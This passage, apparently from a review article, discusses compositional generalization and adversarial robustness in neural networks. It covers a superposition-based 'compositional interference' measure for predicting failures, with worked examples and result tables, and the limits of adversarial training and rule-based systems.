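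The rest of the failures have other causes. Many of the errors look like bad arithmetic, which could trip up even a network that knew every rule of integration, because it would still have to do calculations such as dividing 88 by 43. The search also found problems, such as 169 sin(4x)/x, whose integrals require special functions absent from the training data, so the network could not have solved them by composing familiar parts. Welleck and colleagues tested only one network, so they could not check whether networks that compose better are also harder to attack. A direct test would need to run the same attacks on many networks that differ in how well they compose.

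### Predicting which combinations will fail

Most tests so far, including Lake and Baroni's first experiments, find failures by running the network on inputs that combine concepts. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to predict failures from the network's internal states for the separate concepts, before anyone has written an input that combines them.

Their method relies on the idea of *superposition*. A network with 64 numbers in its internal vector can keep only 64 concepts completely separate, by giving each a direction at right angles to all the others. Many researchers think networks store far more concepts by letting the directions overlap. If only a few concepts are active at once, a perfect decoder could still recover them exactly. Lu and colleagues suspect that real networks decode imperfectly, so concepts with similar directions get mixed up when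 an input involves both.

They measure this overlap with a quantity called compositional interference. For a set of concepts S whose directions are the vectors a₁, a₂ and so on,

CI = maxᵢ (1/|S|) Σⱼ≠ᵢ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|,

where |S| is the number of directions in the set and the cosine is 0 for vectors at right angles. For each concept, the formula adds up the sizes of its cosines with all the others and divides by the number of directions. The result is the largest of these totals, which belongs to the concept that overlaps most with the rest. With only two concepts, this is half the size of their cosine.

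Suppose a network stores "jump" as the two-dimensional vector (0.6, 0.8), "twice" as (0.8, 0.6) and "left" as (0.8, −0.6). Each vector has length 1, so the cosine similarity of any two is their dot product.

| Combination | Cosine | Interference |
|---|---|---|
| "jump" and "twice" | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96 | 0.96 / 2 = 0.48 |
| "jump" and "left" | 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0 | 0 |
| "twice" and "left" | 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.28 | 0.28 / 2 = 0.14 |
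| All three | "twice" overlaps most: 0.96 + 0.28 = 1.24 | 1.24 / 3 = 0.41 |

The method predicts that this network will have more trouble with "jump twice" than with "jump left". Suppose a later layer checks for "twice" by taking the dot product of the internal state with the vector for "twice". The result is 1 when the state contains only "twice" and 0.96 when it contains only "jump", so the check barely distinguishes the two words. The same check for "left" gives 1 for "left" and 0 for "jump".

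A real network's concept vectors are not known in advance, so Lu and colleagues estimate them. On SCAN, they average the network's internal state at a word such as "jump" over the training commands that contain it. For a question that takes two steps, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*, they use the states for "author of *1984*" and "birth year of George Orwell". For a fact in another language, they use the state for the English version of the question and the directions along which the network's states vary most across ordinary text in that language.

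They also subtract the average state of each group of similar inputs, because otherwise the angles mostly reflect the type of prompt. With this step, more interference was associated with fewer correct answers to two-step questions (a correlation of −0.21), as the theory predicts, but without it the correlation was +0.18.

They then rank combinations from highest to lowest interference and check whether the failures come near the top. For each failure, they calculate the share of failures among the combinations ranked at or above it, and the score is roughly the average of these shares. A random ranking scores about the same as the overall failure rate, so that rate is the baseline.

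| Task and model | Failure rate | Score of the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, trained on 4% of commands, 64-dimensional Transformer | 0.209 | 0.319 |
| SCAN, trained on 8% of commands, 64-dimensional Transformer | 0.043 | 0.146 |
| Two-step questions, Llama 3.2 (3 billion weights) | 0.784 | 0.873 |
| Two-step questions, OLMo (7 billion) | 0.786 | 0.836 |
| Two-step questions, Qwen2.5 (14 billion) | 0.603 | 0.699 |
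| Facts in Dutch, Llama 3.2 | 0.219 | 0.419 |
| Facts in Korean, Llama 3.2 | 0.710 | 0.769 |
| Facts in Chinese, Qwen2.5 | 0.237 | 0.226 |

The failure rates on two-step questions are high because Lu and colleagues kept only questions whose two halves the model could answer separately. Llama 3.2 still got 78% of the combined questions wrong.

On SCAN, interference predicted which commands a network would get right better than a random ranking did, for every network that was neither almost perfect nor almost always wrong. Longer commands are harder and contain more concepts, but the relationship mostly held among commands with the same number of concepts. It was weaker for the shortest commands, where a typical error was to jump three times for "jump twice". In 11 of 13 settings, interference was also more closely related to correct answers than were simple counts of how often words occurred,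 alone or together, in training.

For facts in other languages, the ranking beat the baseline in all ten languages with Llama 3.2. With two other models, it did so in 19 of 20 combinations of language and model, all except Chinese with Qwen2.5. Qwen's training data include a lot of Chinese, so it may store some facts directly in Chinese instead of combining an English fact with the Chinese language. If so, there is no reason to expect the angle between the two to predict its mistakes.

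Interference predicts accuracy, but only weakly for single questions. When Lu and colleagues sort the two-step questions into bins by interference, its correlation with accuracy is above 0.85 in magnitude, but for single questions it is only −0.21. High interference is therefore a reason to test a combination, but it doesn't reliably predict failure. Another experiment suggests that much of the signal comes from the training data. Lu and colleagues trained 75 similar networks on identical SCAN data with different random starting weights, and used each network's ranking to predict the failures of every other. When they ordered the rankings from worst to best at predicting a network's failures, the network's own ranking came 42nd out of 75 on average, against 38th by chance. A network's own geometry adds some information, but the other networks' rankings were often just as good.

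The evidence is also correlational, because nobody moved two concept vectors apart inside a working network to see whether the failures stopped. Lu and colleagues suggest that superposition may also explain ordinary adversarial examples, since a small change to the input can shift many overlapping concepts at once. If so, compositional failures and adversarial vulnerability would share a cause. Lu and colleagues did not test whether inputs with high interference are easier to attack.

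### Why testers need predictions

As in the counting argument about training data, the number of combinations grows too quickly to test them all easily. Suppose a company wants to know whether its model can recall 1,000 facts in each of 50 languages. A full test requires 50,000 questions, most of which somebody has to translate. Lu and colleagues' method requires only the model's internal states for 1,000 English questions and for a sample of ordinary text in each of the 50 languages. The company can then rank all 50,000 combinations and pay for translations of the few hundred that look most likely to fail.

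The ranking is most useful when failures are rare, because random testing then finds few of them. On the SCAN network that failed on 4.3% of commands, a tester choosing commands at random would find about four failures per hundred. The ranking scored more than three times the baseline on this network, but the network still handled many of the flagged commands correctly.

Earlier methods do not offer this saving. Huang and colleagues, like Jia and Liang, evaluated models on finished inputs, and An and Du's homomorphism error needs the internal state for each combined expression. Welleck and colleagues' search finds failures that nobody thought of, but it has to run the network on every candidate and needs a program to check the answers, which does not exist for most questions about the world.

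To use Lu and colleagues' method, a tester needs access to the model's internal states, which companies rarely give to outsiders, and has to decide in advance which concepts to combine. The method still involves testing some combinations, since Lu and colleagues used 10% of the test examples to choose which layer to measure. They also tested no model with more than 14 billion weights. A ranking of likely failures would be as useful to an attacker who has the model's weights as it is to a tester.

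### What composition does not protect against

Many adversarial examples have nothing to do with how parts combine. A rule for combining words applies only once a reader has identified the words, so it gives no meaning to "jmup twice", where "jump" is misspelled. A network can guess the intended word from context or similar spellings, but this guessing is not composition. Griffiths and colleagues describe language models' sensitivity to capitalisation and spelling, which is a problem of this kind that better composition would not obviously fix.

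Strict composition can make errors caused by noisy input worse. If someone types "The company used its supplier" for "The company sued its supplier", a model that computes the meaning only from the words in the sentence will produce a clear but wrong interpretation. A model that also uses the rest of a document about a court case may detect the mistake. Dankers and colleagues' translation models changed their output because of irrelevant context, which is a fault, but the same sensitivity to context lets a model recover from noise.

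Composition would, however, spare developers from patching one weakness after another. The usual defence is to add examples of an attack to the training data. Nie and colleagues showed that the benefit can be narrow by training a recurrent network with 20,000 extra examples of one of their two attacks in each pass through the data.

| Extra training examples | Swapped subject and object, correct (%) | Moved adjective, correct (%) |
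|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 4.8 |
| Swapped subject and object | 99.1 | 6.5 |
| Moved adjective | 1.0 | 99.6 |

Training on moved adjectives lowered the score on swaps from 2.1% to 1.0%. The score was already near zero, so the drop is weak evidence for Nie and colleagues' view that training on one attack can hurt overall robustness. It is clearer that neither kind of training helped much with the other attack. After training on swaps, the network also called 26.9% of the moved-adjective pairs contradictions, up from 9.6%, as if it had learned that two sentences with the same words in a different order must contradict each other. Training on both attacks would fix both, but Nie and colleagues expect that a third, such as exchanging the verbs of a main clause and a subordinate clause, would still fool the network.

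A set of explicit rules would handle all three attacks, since it applies to any sentence it can parse, but it would fail on sentences it cannot parse. Sinha, Premsri and Kordjamshidi (2024) write in *A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models* that hand-designed grammars are brittle when used alone on raw and noisy data. They give no experiment for this, but it agrees with the history of SHRDLU and LUNAR. An unexpected phrasing could therefore serve an attacker as well as a distracting sentence does.

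Hybrid systems such as LeAR are designed to combine the benefits of neural networks and rules. A trained network builds a tree, and rules then combine the words according to it. The network can learn to tolerate some noise, but it can also make mistakes. If an attacker gets it to build the wrong tree, the rules will produce the wrong meaning even when applied correctly.
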